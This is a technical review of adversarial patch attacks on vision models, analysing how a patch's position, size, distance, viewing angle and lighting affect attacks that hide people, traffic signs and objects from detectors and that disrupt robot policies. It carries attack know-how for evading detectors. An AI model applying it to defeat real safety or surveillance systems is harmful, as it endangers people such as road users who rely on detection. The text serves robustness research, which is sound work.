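A patch can still fool a model from a misaligned position if the attacker optimises it for that position. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compared patches that filled one square of a transformer's grid with patches centred on the corner where four squares meet. For an ordinarily trained DeiT-small, the aligned patches achieved a much higher loss, but both kinds reduced accuracy to zero. When Gu and colleagues made patches at arbitrary positions, the share of images fooled fell moderately, from 61.5% to 47.9%. The much larger drops in the table came from moving a patch after it was made.

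### The edges of the image

Convolutional networks usually surround the image with a border of zeros, which alters the features near the edge. A pixel near the edge also lies within fewer receptive fields than one in the middle, so it has fewer ways to affect the output.

Gu and colleagues found that adversarial patches on ResNet were most successful near the centre of the image, while those on DeiT were about equally successful everywhere. Since most ImageNet photographs have the main object in the middle, they repeated the ResNet test with photographs whose objects were in the corners. The centre was still the most vulnerable area, so the objects' position did not explain the result. It's unclear how far this applies to detectors, because a classifier combines features from the entire image into one answer, whereas a detector scores each box mainly from the features around it. For a detector,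 the patch's distance from the centre of the object may matter more than its distance from the centre of the image.

Other studies tested detectors near image edges, but without patches. *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* (2020) moved objects around the frame and found that detection rates and confidence fell near the border, most of all in the corners. For the smallest objects, the detection rate was still 10 to 15 percentage points lower 75 pixels from the border. *Mind the Pad* (2020) traced blind spots in a traffic-light detector to zero padding at the border. When the researchers padded with mirrored adjacent pixels instead, the detector found lights it had missed.

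Zero padding may not fully explain why detectors perform better on central objects. *Zone Evaluation* (2023) also found this pattern, but attributes it to differences in what objects look like in the middle and at the border of photographs. Whatever the cause, an object near the border may start with a smaller detection margin, which would make it easier to hide, but a patch there may have less influence, which would make the attack weaker. Because these effects work in opposite directions, researchers have to repeat the clean and plain-patch controls at every position.

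### Searching for the most damaging position

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) mapped positions much more densely in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, although they attacked ImageNet classifiers, not detectors. To build their dataset, PatchMap, they pasted ten existing universal patches at three sizes onto 224 × 224 images, at positions two pixels apart, and recorded ResNet-50's prediction for each placement. Testing every combination would take about 19 billion placements, and they ran about 110 million. Excluding positions where the patch would overhang the edge cannot explain that gap, so the maps must cover a small share of the possible combinations of image and patch.

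One 50-pixel-wide patch, designed to make classifiers label images "plate", caused a mistake from at least one position in 84% of the images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. At 10 pixels wide, it still did so in 69%. The 10-pixel patch covers 0.2% of the image (100 of 50,176 pixels), although Kimhi and colleagues describe it as covering barely 2%. The 25-pixel and 50-pixel versions cover about 1.2% and 5.0%.

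These success rates are for the best position on each image, chosen after thousands of attempts. Some images are so close to being misclassified that a plain square would probably succeed somewhere too. The results for placement rules that choose a position in advance are more informative:

| Placement of the 50-pixel "plate" patch on ResNet-50 | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random | 39% |
| Best of four preset offsets from the centre | 32% |
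| Guided by the object's location | 46% |

The guided rule uses a separate segmentation network to estimate how likely each pixel is to belong to an object. It then places the patch where the sum of these probabilities is highest, which hides as much of the object as possible. Kimhi and colleagues report no results for a plain patch in the same positions, so covering the object could explain some or all of the 7-point gain over random placement. Covering is a less likely explanation for very small patches. With a 10-pixel patch on ResNet-18, they report success rates of 27% for guided placement and 18% for random placement. But even a small square can hide an important detail such as an eye, so a plain-patch control is still needed to tell whether covering explains the gain.

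*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, a newer attack that optimises the patch's position as well as its pattern. PatchBandit has access to a detector's output scores but not its internal workings. It alternates between choosing a position and adjusting the pattern there, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. It learns to choose positions using a few features, including how close a position is to an object, how much texture it has and whether it touches the border. An attack succeeds if the detector's score for the image's original top category falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less.

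The researchers then removed the contextual features, leaving a simpler trial-and-error rule for choosing positions. The success rate hardly changed, going from 77.5% to 78.9% on YOLOv5, from 89.7% to 89.6% on Faster R-CNN and from 59.1% to 61.3% on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The features reduced the median number of queries on Faster R-CNN from 353 to 177, but did not reduce it on the other two detectors.

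The result suggests that an attacker who can adapt the patch's pattern and size to its position has little need for a good rule about where to start. It doesn't show that position is unimportant to these detectors, because both versions could try different positions and made a new pattern for each image. Position is likely to matter more for a printed universal patch, because its pattern and size can't be adapted.

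### The same patch under an object and elsewhere on a table

Robot experiments provide a cleaner comparison, because the patch stays the same and only its location changes. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attacked five robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its simulator tests placed a 25 cm square patch either under an object the robot had to handle or at one of three fixed spots on the tabletop, with 400 trials for each policy and location. The table shows how often the robot completed its task. For the fixed spots, it gives only the most harmful one for each policy. It also includes results for an unoptimised random pattern under the object.

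| Policy | No patch | Random pattern under object | Adversarial patch at worst fixed spot | Adversarial patch under object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 76.0% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 75.3% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 50.0% | 24.3% |

With every policy, the adversarial patch did more harm under the object than at the fixed spots. Some of that harm came from having any unfamiliar pattern under the object. For FastWAM, a random pattern there was more disruptive than the adversarial patch at any fixed spot. But this does not explain the whole difference. Under the object, the adversarial patch lowered FastWAM's success by 27 points more than the random pattern did, which is larger than the patch's entire effect of 19.5 points at the worst fixed spot. The same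 was true for the other four policies.

Training may also confound this result, because Liu and colleagues optimised the patch only for positions under the first object to be moved in each task. The patch was therefore not trained for the fixed spots, much as Pavlitskaya and colleagues' central patch was not trained for any other position. A second experiment partly answers this concern. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the same patch under the second object. The robots completed only 10 of 300 trials, and in 87% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly. The patch evidently worked outside the exact positions it was trained for, and it mainly affected the object above it.

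These policies control a robot and do not output boxes, so the result may not carry over to detectors. The robots also have a wrist camera that approaches the target with the gripper. During the grasp, a patch under the target probably fills more of that camera's view than one across the table would, so moving the patch may also have changed its apparent size.

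## Viewing angle, distance and lighting in real scenes

A printed patch has one fixed pattern, but a camera records it differently from every position and in every light. Two scenes can therefore seem to affect a patch differently when all that changed was where the camera stood. To a good approximation, the width of a flat patch in the image is

width in pixels = f × w × cos θ / d

where w is the patch's real width, d its distance from the camera, θ the angle at which it is turned away, and f the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If f is 1,000, a patch 20 cm wide covers 200 pixels at 1 m, 40 pixels at 5 m, and 20 pixels at 5 m when turned away by 60°. An object wearing the patch shrinks with distance in the same proportion, so the patch still covers the same share of it, but fewer pixels carry the pattern.

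### Why distance can help or hinder an attack

Field tests have produced conflicting results on how distance affects patch attacks. Zheng and colleagues filmed a printed patch with a phone and found that the attack weakened with distance, with the detector's AP rising from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a person walking from 5 m to 30 m away from the camera. Under attack, Faster R-CNN and a version of DETR still detected the person fairly reliably at close range but did worse farther away. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), an early study of patterned stop signs, also found that nearby signs were hard to hide from a detector.

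The physical tests in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) show how both trends can arise. As the camera moved away from cut-out figures of people, detection got worse even with no patch or a random one, and the trained patches had less effect. Which trend dominates probably depends on the range tested. When the person is close, the detector's confidence is well above the detection threshold, and it is easier to see the patch weaken with distance. Near the limit of its range, the detector may miss the person even without a patch. In the recordings for *AdvSerial*, poor light alone shortened the clean detectors' stable range by 2 to 5 m, so a missed detection in those last few metres is weak evidence that the attack worked.

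### Mapping where a fixed patch works

Yuan and Zhang built AdvScene to change the view while keeping the patch, the object and the place the same. They photograph a real scene from many positions and rebuild it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. A renderer can then draw the scene from positions they did not photograph. They pick one photograph, the anchor view, and optimise a patch for it. To put the patch into the 3D scene, they recolour blobs on the object's surface and add smaller ones to reproduce the pattern's fine detail. Constraints hold the new blobs against the surface and penalise changes elsewhere in the scene.

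They call the set of views from which the patch succeeds its operational envelope:

E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here θ describes a complete view, Θ is the set of views under study, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Nine numbers define a view: three for the camera's rotation in place (yaw, pitch and roll), three for its position around the object (azimuth, elevation and distance), and three for the zoom and the horizontal and vertical shift of the picture. Yuan and Zhang tried 91 values of each number with three noise variants, which gave 2,457 rendered views per scene. They varied one number at a time, so they measured the envelope along nine lines rather than its full shape. For example, a patch might still work after either a 20° change in azimuth or a 40% increase in distance, but fail when the two are combined.

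### Checking the rebuilt scenes against photographs

Yuan and Zhang tested whether the renderings could substitute for real photographs, using seven scenes, three with a traffic sign and four with an everyday object such as a laptop or a binder. They printed each patch, attached it to the object and photographed it from many positions, taking about 305 images per scene. They then rendered the same views in AdvScene. For comparison, they tried a flat overlay, the usual shortcut, which warps the digital patch to suit the view and pastes it onto a clean rendering. The table gives the ASR for each method.

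| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more | 0–15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
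| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% consistency for AdvScene, which is 100% minus the 0.70-point difference in overall ASR in the bottom row. That figure overstates AdvScene's accuracy because errors in different rows cancel. AdvScene was 5.3 points too low in one row and 17.5 points too high in another. By the same measure, the overlay scores 93.54%, despite being wrong by almost 60 points for close views at steep angles. The mean absolute error over the eight rows is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19.0 for the overlay, so AdvScene is still clearly better but not accurate to within a point. Its worst errors are at 3 m or more, where the object covers fewer pixels and small mistakes in the reconstruction probably matter more. Yuan and Zhang therefore base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

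In the column for the printed patch, success ranged from almost never to two-thirds of the time depending on the camera's position, which could therefore produce a large apparent scene effect. The steep angle can't be the whole reason for the 0.19%, because angles of 45° or more also gave the highest success rate, at 1–3 m. A shortage of pixels can't be the reason either, because a patch at a given angle looks larger from closer up. Perhaps the rows contain different mixtures of the seven objects, and some objects had stronger patches. A breakdown by object would show whether this explains the difference.

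For this check, Yuan and Zhang tested the photographs on an image classifier, a vision transformer, rather than on a detector. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the particular wrong label the attacker wanted, which is a different goal from hiding an object. Good agreement for that classifier makes it more likely that the renderings are also realistic enough for detectors, but Yuan and Zhang did not compare printed patches with rendered ones on either of the detectors they later studied.

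### What the rendered views show about detectors

The larger study used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from Waymo. Yuan and Zhang tested hiding attacks on YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, and measured the gain from the patch by subtracting the failures that occurred without it. In CO3D, hiding attacks worked over a wider range of views than attacks that had to produce a particular label, but their gain fell when the camera's direction or distance changed a lot, or when the object moved far from its original place in the frame. Different changes of view weakened the patch most for each detector, so a good position for attacking one may not be good for attacking the other.

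Zoom gives the clearest evidence that a patch's projected size matters, because it changes the number of pixels the patch covers without changing the viewing angle. Patches became less effective as the camera zoomed out and more effective as it zoomed in, until the effect levelled off or the picture lost too much of the surroundings. Larger patches also had higher success rates but still failed at some distances and angles. Round and square patches performed about equally well.

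On Waymo, the gain dropped faster and unevenly, and moving the camera one way from the anchor view could reduce it far more than moving the other way. Geometry alone predicts much of this. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the anchor view is usually already oblique. If the sign is turned 30° away from the camera, moving the camera so that the angle grows to 50° makes the patch appear 26% narrower, while reducing the angle to 10° makes it appear 14% wider.

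How a patch is trained also limits the views from which it works. Yuan and Zhang tested this with targeted attacks on classifiers, using different amounts of EOT. Without EOT, patches worked almost only near the anchor view. Weak EOT, with rotations of up to 5° and size changes of up to 5%, helped only slightly. Their default setting allowed rotations of up to 20° and scaling from 0.7 to 1.25, roughly equivalent to viewing the object from 0.8 to 1.4 times the original distance. This greatly enlarged the range of successful views. Allowing rotations of up to 30° and scaling from 0.6 to 1.4 brought no consistent further improvement.

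Most of the benefit came from training with geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Training only with blur, noise and image compression achieved almost nothing, and a penalty on colours that printers can't reproduce made little difference. But these tests didn't involve printing the patches or changing the lighting, so they couldn't measure any advantage of a patch that survives poor printing or strong shade.

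### How little of this isolates the background

Nearly all the variables in AdvScene describe the camera. Moving the camera around an object changes what is behind it, but also changes the shape of the object and patch in the image. Shifting the picture sideways cuts off some of the surroundings and moves the object in the frame, so neither change isolates the effect of the background.

In one experiment, Yuan and Zhang optimised a patch for an object in one scene, such as a book, and put it on objects of the same category in other scenes. The rate at which the detector gave the attacker's chosen label fell close to the rate without any patch. They conclude that a patch's effectiveness depends strongly on the scene. The experiment shows that these patches were not universal, but not whether the background was responsible, because the view, the lighting and the object itself also changed.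 A different book has a different cover, and a patch optimised from a single view of one book has little reason to work on another.

A simulator could separate these causes. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a driving simulator to record clean, random-noise and adversarial versions of the same scene with identical camera positions, weather and sunlight. Adding a version with a different background would give all the images needed for the patch-by-background test, although simulated streets may not look enough like real ones for the result to apply outside the simulator.

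### Turning the patch and turning the camera

In AdvScene, rolling the camera affected success less than most other changes did. Results from Schack and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their indoor scene, an off-object patch kept working when they tilted it away from the camera by up to about 40°, but it lost its effect when they kept it facing the camera and turned it like a wheel by more than 20°. The width formula fits the tolerance to tilting, since a patch tilted by 40° keeps 77% of its width, but it doesn't explain the failure under rotation, since turning the patch like a wheel doesn't shrink it.

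The two experiments rotated different things. AdvScene rolled the camera, which rotates the whole picture and leaves the patch's position and orientation on the object unchanged. Schack and colleagues rotated only the patch and left the objects upright. The AdvScene patches were also trained with in-plane rotations of up to 20°. A direct comparison would use the same patch and rotate the patch alone, then the object alone, then the camera.

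Schack and colleagues also rotated an on-object patch and tested it on YOLOv5. The table shows the detector's average confidence in each object. Rotating the patch about the y-axis tilts it away from the camera, and rotating it about the z-axis turns it like a wheel.

| Object | No patch | Patch facing camera | y-axis, −60° / +60° | z-axis, −60° / +60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.49 |
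| Cup | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.14 | 0.69 / 0.06 |
| Bottle | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.22 |

The bottle stayed hidden from the detector when the patch rotated in its own plane in either direction, but tilting the patch brought the detector's confidence almost back to normal. For the cup and the racket, the effect depended heavily on the direction of rotation. These are small tests, and Schack and colleagues acknowledge that they could not place the patch equally well on every object. Still, the angles at which the patch works evidently vary between objects, even in one room.

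Patch size had a similarly abrupt effect. On the racket, a 7 cm patch left the confidence at 0.86, while an 11 cm patch reduced it to 0.09. For the person, confidence fell from 0.68 with a 4 cm patch to 0.17 with a 7 cm patch. Moving the camera back slightly might therefore make as much difference.

### Bright light and coloured light

Overexposure can destroy a pattern that dim light would only weaken. Suppose three parts of a patch have pixel values of 120, 180 and 240. Halving the light gives about 60, 90 and 120, which preserves the pattern at lower contrast. Increasing the light by a factor of 2.2 would give 264, 396 and 528, but a camera with a maximum value of 255 clips all three to white. This is probably why the off-object patch that Schack and colleagues tested failed once the image began to clip. When they brightened the scene digitally, the digital patch kept working over the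 whole brightness range.

The on-object patch that Schack and colleagues tested behaved differently. As the room went from 4 to 61 lux, the detector's confidence in the person wearing the patch fell from 0.63 to 0.01, so the attack appeared to strengthen. For the racket, confidence instead rose from 0.06 at 10 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux. They suggest that the on-object patch clipped less because it had fewer bright spots, but this does not explain the racket result. They report confidence without a patch only for normal light, so some of the change for the person could be due to the light itself.

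In the test with coloured light, YOLOv3 performed about equally well under every lamp colour when there was no patch, but the patch stopped working under blue to purple light (hues of roughly 200° to 300°). The detector's general difficulty with the scene therefore doesn't explain the patch's failure.

Schack and colleagues then tried to reproduce the lamp's effect digitally. They trained a small neural network to choose the changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue that best matched a real photograph. In one matched pair of images with the patch, the detector's mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the simulation. A lower mAP means a stronger attack, so the simulation greatly overstated the patch's effect. This is only one pair, though, and the matching network had just 28 images for training, validation and testing combined, so a better simulation might narrow the gap.

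Some gap is to be expected because a lamp can only reveal the colours that its light contains. Under a bluish lamp that gives off full blue light but only a tenth as much red and green, red ink with RGB values of (200, 30, 30) would appear as (20, 3, 30), and green ink with values of (30, 200, 30) as (3, 20, 30). The two inks, which contrast strongly in white light, would be almost the same dark colour. A digital change of hue shifts both colours around the colour wheel but keeps them distinct.

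### What photographs of real places add

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) collected 1,011 pictures that 20 volunteers took of 60 printed patches in public places. The patches were designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there, so the results show how well printed patterns work in ordinary photographs, but not how well a patch hides an object. The table gives the share of patches that made the detector they were designed for report the intended object. "Small" patches cover less than 10% of the image.

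| Detector | Digital, all | Photographed, all | Digital, small | Photographed, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

In the first two columns, most patches do far worse when printed and photographed, but much of that gap comes from a difference in size. The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones typically covered about 2%. Among small patches, the gap is only a few points for SSD and RetinaNet, and for Faster R-CNN the photographed patches did better than the digital ones.

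APRICOT provides less evidence about angle. Patches made to attack Faster R-CNN succeeded against it in 21% of photographs taken nearly head-on and 16% of those taken at a moderate angle, with angles judged by eye. They failed in all nine photographs taken at angles above 45°, but nine is too few to establish much.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, gave up printing in exchange for more control. They took 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs and added digital patches, adjusting each patch to the sign's perspective and lighting. The lighting adjustment is

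P′ = αP + β

where P is the patch's original pixel value, α sets the contrast and β the brightness. For a sign in shade with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a pattern that originally ran from 0 to 1 runs only from 0.1 to 0.4. They chose this method by comparing its results with 44 pairs of real photographs of signs with and without a printed patch.

Under these conditions, a patch 10 inches square raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 percentage points. This increase includes any signs missed only because the patch covered part of them. Hingun and colleagues also compared real signs, grouped by shape and size, with artificial signs pasted onto street backgrounds. On Faster R-CNN, the attack success rate was 73.1% for artificial signs and 39.2% for real ones. Without a patch, the detector missed about 20% of both, so the real signs were no harder to detect. Part of the gap may come from variety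 among the real signs, since the artificial test used the same image of each type of sign to make the patch and to test it.

Lighting mattered more than perspective in REAP. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the ASR by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 points on YOLOF, a one-stage detector, while simplifying the perspective changed it less. This is consistent with the large effects of geometry in AdvScene, because the two papers tested different things. REAP's comparison left out the effect of distance, since even its simplest geometric method scaled the patch to fit the sign, and AdvScene did not vary the lighting.

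Training patches with varied colours did not overcome the problem. When Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes to the optimisation, Faster R-CNN missed between 15.5% and 16.1% of signs, compared with 15.4% without them. The changes may have been too mild to imitate real shade, or a pattern that has lost most of its contrast may have too little signal left for any training to recover.

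## How patches that do not touch an object can hide it

The patches on street signs were placed on the signs they hid, but some patches in the corner of a picture make a detector miss objects elsewhere in the frame without changing any of those objects' pixels. According to the contextual-features explanation, a detector learns to use an object's surroundings as evidence that the object is there, and the patch corrupts that evidence.

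This explanation combines two claims. The weaker one is that pixels outside an object's box can change the box's score, so a patch can affect detection without touching the object. The stronger one is that the patch works through meaningful context. For example, a detector may have learned that boats usually appear on water, and a patch might hide a boat by making the scene look like a place without boats. The weaker claim could be true even if the stronger one is false.

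### What ordinary objects do to distant detections

When Zlotnikov and colleagues swapped the backgrounds behind objects, misses rose sharply although the objects hardly changed, which is good evidence that detectors depend on natural surroundings. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) made a smaller change in *The Elephant in the Room*. They pasted an object from one COCO photograph into another at many positions and compared the detections with those in the unedited scene. When they moved an elephant around a living room, a Faster R-CNN detector stopped detecting a cup at some positions and a book at others, and once relabelled a chair as a couch.

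Such effects were uncommon when the pasted object covered none of the original detections. Rosenfeld and colleagues matched the boxes before and after pasting and averaged their overlap, counting a lost box as zero. Across 29 images, this average fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of all positions, but at only 4.5% of the positions without covering. Losing one object among many lowers the average only slightly, but in any image with fewer than 20 detections it is enough to bring the average below 0.95. The average fell below that stricter threshold at 9% of the positions without covering.

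Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes. One is non-maximum suppression. If the pasted object hides object A, a box that A's box had suppressed may reappear and suppress another, so a local change spreads. Another is interference between features, which they demonstrated on a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. When they blacked out everything outside the box, the label stayed the same. When they also blacked out the non-cat pixels inside the box, the label changed to "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog". The noise depicted nothing, so pixels outside a box can apparently change its label without suggesting a different kind of scene, though this is only one photograph.

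### An optimised patch in the corner

Saha and colleagues ran the main experiment on hiding objects with patches that do not touch them. They used the YOLOv2 detector and PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled categories, and put a 100-pixel patch in the top-left corner, where it did not overlap the target objects. They started with a black square and adjusted it to lower the target category's class probability wherever the detector should have found that category. They stopped when the detector no longer reported the category or after 250 steps.

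These per-image patches lowered mAP by 20.6 points. The white, noise and out-of-context control patches hardly changed it, so the drop came from the optimised pattern.

Universal patches worked as well as per-image patches. Saha and colleagues optimised one patch per category on half of the photographs and tested it on the other half, where mAP fell from 76.85% to 56.24%. A per-image patch should be at least as strong as a universal one, so the equal drops of 20.6 points probably mean that 250 steps were too few to find the best per-image patches. The universal result is more useful here because it shows that a patch does not have to be tailored to one scene. Universal patches also worked on driving photographs from the KITTI dataset, where AP fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

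The corner patch could also affect other parts of the output. Patches optimised to lower objectness reduced mAP from 76.04% to 58.49%. Saha and colleagues also tried to make the detector give every object in a picture the same wrong label. Scored against those false labels, mAP rose from zero to 18.61%, so the patch sometimes changed the label of an object far from it.

The effect depended heavily on the patch's size:

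| Patch width | mAP, per-image patches | mAP, universal patches |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 76.04% | 76.85% |
| 50 pixels | 73.77% | 76.47% |
| 75 pixels | 66.79% | 72.25% |
| 100 pixels | 55.42% | 56.24% |

Halving the patch's width from 100 to 50 pixels cuts its area to a quarter, but it cuts the per-image effect to about a ninth and almost eliminates the universal effect. This may be partly because a larger patch in the corner also extends closer to the objects.

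### Making the detector less dependent on surroundings

If the patch works through information from outside the box, training the detector to use less of that information should weaken the attack. Saha and colleagues tested this by training several versions of YOLOv2 and making new universal patches for each. The table shows each version's mAP.

| Detector | Clean | Attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
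| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85% | 56.24% | 20.61 |
| 1 × 1 filters in later layers | 59.55% | 59.57% | −0.02 |
| Trained with out-of-context objects | 65.67% | 60.35% | 5.32 |
| Gradient penalty on features | 76.09% | 64.84% | 11.25 |
| Gradient penalty on input pixels | 65.80% | 48.97% | 16.83 |
| Trained on patched images (30-step patches) | 70.47% | 50.47% | 20.00 |
| Trained on patched images (2,000-step patches) | 64.01% | 41.55% | 22.46 |

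The version with 1 × 1 filters comes closest to a causal test. Its later layers cannot bring in information from farther away, and the attack had no effect on it. This version is also a weaker detector, but it probably still had room to get worse, since the detector in the last row had a clean mAP only about 4 points higher and lost more than 22 points under attack.

The out-of-context version kept the ordinary architecture, but Saha and colleagues trained it on photographs with objects pasted in from other training photographs, which made an object's surroundings a less reliable guide to what it was. It lost only 5.3 points. This is the best evidence in this set for the stronger claim about meaningful context, because the training specifically weakened the association between objects and scenes. But the training also showed the detector many pasted objects, so it may have learned to ignore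 any pasted material, including adversarial patches, whatever it depicted.

The gradient penalty acts directly on the detector's sensitivity to its surroundings. Let y be the confidence of a detected object and Aₖ(i, j) the activation of channel k at location (i, j) in an intermediate layer. The total sensitivity of y to that location is

β(i, j) = Σₖ |∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)|

Dividing by the sum over all locations gives the location's share of the sensitivity:

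β̂(i, j) = β(i, j) / Σ β

Training then adds the following term to the usual loss:

penalty = −Σ β̂(i, j), summed over locations inside the object's box

If 60% of the sensitivity lies inside the box, the penalty is −0.6. The penalty reaches its minimum of −1 when all of the sensitivity is inside, so training pushes the detector to base each box on features inside it.

This nearly halved the damage, from 20.6 points to 11.3. It could not be expected to remove all the damage, because each activation in the intermediate layer already depends on pixels around its location, some of them outside the box. The penalty also limits only the response to small changes, whereas a patch is a large change.

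The penalty prevented about 9 points of damage but lowered clean mAP by only 0.8, so most of the sensitivity it removed must have contributed little to ordinary detection. This fits better with a patch that exploits unnecessary sensitivity to areas outside the object than with one that disrupts evidence the detector needs. The detector may still use some helpful context after the penalty, though, and the remaining damage could depend on it.

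### Lost objects and false boxes

The first corner patch against detectors, presented in *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), was instead trained to be the only object that the detector would find. With a 20-pixel patch labeled "television", the detector's candidate regions concentrated on the patch, and the mAP of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC fell from 75.10% to 0.98%.

False boxes can't explain all of that drop, because a false television can lower the AP only for televisions, and the scores for the other categories collapsed too. The detector must have lost or misplaced boxes on real objects. But DPatch had no limit on its pixel values, and removing that limit also strengthened Lee and Kolter's attack. Their randomly placed patch with valid colours left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 13.8%, while a fixed corner patch without the colour limit left it with 0.25%.

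Lee and Kolter also found that their patch attracted most of the detector's candidate boxes, and that zebra stripes had emerged in its pattern. In the test with valid colours, zebras had the lowest AP of any category, 1.27%, possibly because the detector often reported a zebra on the patch. A patch can attract many detections without hiding much, because YOLO scores each candidate separately and non-maximum suppression deletes only overlapping boxes.

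Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*. They remade all three patches for YOLOv2 with valid colours, at the same size and in the same corner, and measured AP for people in photographs where nobody overlapped the patch. They then tested the patches on a YOLOv2 with different weights, and finally moved them to the bottom-right corner. In each pair below, the first figure counts false boxes on the patch and the second ignores them.

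| Patch | Original network and position | Different network weights | Opposite corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 76.13% | 80.01% |
| DPatch | 71.42% / 75.01% | 73.34% / 75.25% | 70.61% / 77.87% |
| Lee and Kolter | 10.56% / 74.36% | 60.35% / 75.42% | 53.02% / 78.73% |
| Saha and colleagues | 59.36% / 59.47% | 75.55% / 75.55% | 74.28% / 75.87% |

In the first column, Lee and Kolter's method had by far the largest effect, lowering AP by 66 points, but the drop was less than 2 points when false boxes on the patch were ignored. The patch made with Saha and colleagues' method lowered AP by about 17 points either way, so almost all of its effect was on detections elsewhere in the image.

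Maps of the detector's output are consistent with this. Labarbarie and colleagues averaged the objectness in each grid cell over the test photographs. DPatch and the patch by Lee and Kolter produced high objectness where they lay, while the patch by Saha and colleagues lowered objectness around itself. Saha's patch also pushed the class probability for "person" towards zero across almost a quarter of the image. If that area was roughly a square in the corner, it extended about 100 pixels beyond the patch.

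Schack and colleagues found that Lee and Kolter's patch greatly lowered YOLOv3's confidence in a nearby tennis racket, so it would be wrong to conclude that the patch hides nothing. Labarbarie and colleagues could have missed a large loss of confidence because they used a threshold of 0.0005 and measured AP, which depends on the order of the scores and not on their absolute size. They also trained the patch in one position, whereas Lee and Kolter had moved theirs around.

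The other two columns show that the effect was fragile. Ignoring false boxes on the patch, Saha and colleagues' method lowered AP by 16.7 points in the original test, but by only 0.6 with different network weights and 4.1 with the patch in the opposite corner. Clean AP is higher in the opposite-corner test because moving the patch changed which photographs qualified. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' central patch also lost most of its effect when they moved it, so the result for position probably reflects training the patch in one place.

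Liu and colleagues had reported the opposite on both points. A DPatch with the label "bicycle" lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 25.14% at a fixed position and 25.51% at random positions, and they concluded that location does not matter. They also found that a patch trained on YOLO worked on Faster R-CNN. The lack of a limit on pixel values may explain much of the disagreement, since a strong enough signal can have an effect even where the detector is only slightly sensitive.

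### A spatial route without meaningful context

A simple model shows how distant pixels could be harmless in ordinary pictures and still give an attacker a way in. Suppose a box's logit depends on n values in the patch area, and changing any one of them by a full unit moves the logit up or down by the same tiny amount g. An attacker who knows the direction for each value can make them all push the logit down. An ordinary pattern pushes in both directions, and most of its effect cancels out:

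optimised pattern: change of about n × g

ordinary pattern: change of about √n × g

A colour patch of 100 × 100 pixels has 30,000 values. If g is 0.0001, the optimised pattern lowers the logit by 3, which reduces a confidence of 0.95 to 0.49. A typical random pattern changes the logit by about 0.02, which is too little to notice.

Real detectors are not linear, and their sensitivity varies from pixel to pixel, so the figures are only illustrative. But the linear model explains several of the results without referring to what the patch depicts. White squares, noise and unrelated objects do nothing because their effects cancel. A detector with different weights has different helpful directions, so a pattern made for the first detector is close to random for the second. Moving the patch has a similar effect unless the patch was trained to tolerate the move. Pixel values outside the normal colour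 range, as in the original DPatch, increase every contribution.

The meaningful-context account explains these results less well. Boats and water appear together in photographs, so two detectors trained on similar photographs should both learn the association, and a patch that exploited it should work on both. Saha and colleagues' unrelated objects should also have done at least some damage. That test was mild, however, because one foreign object in a corner leaves most of the scene intact. Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the entire background and found a large effect.

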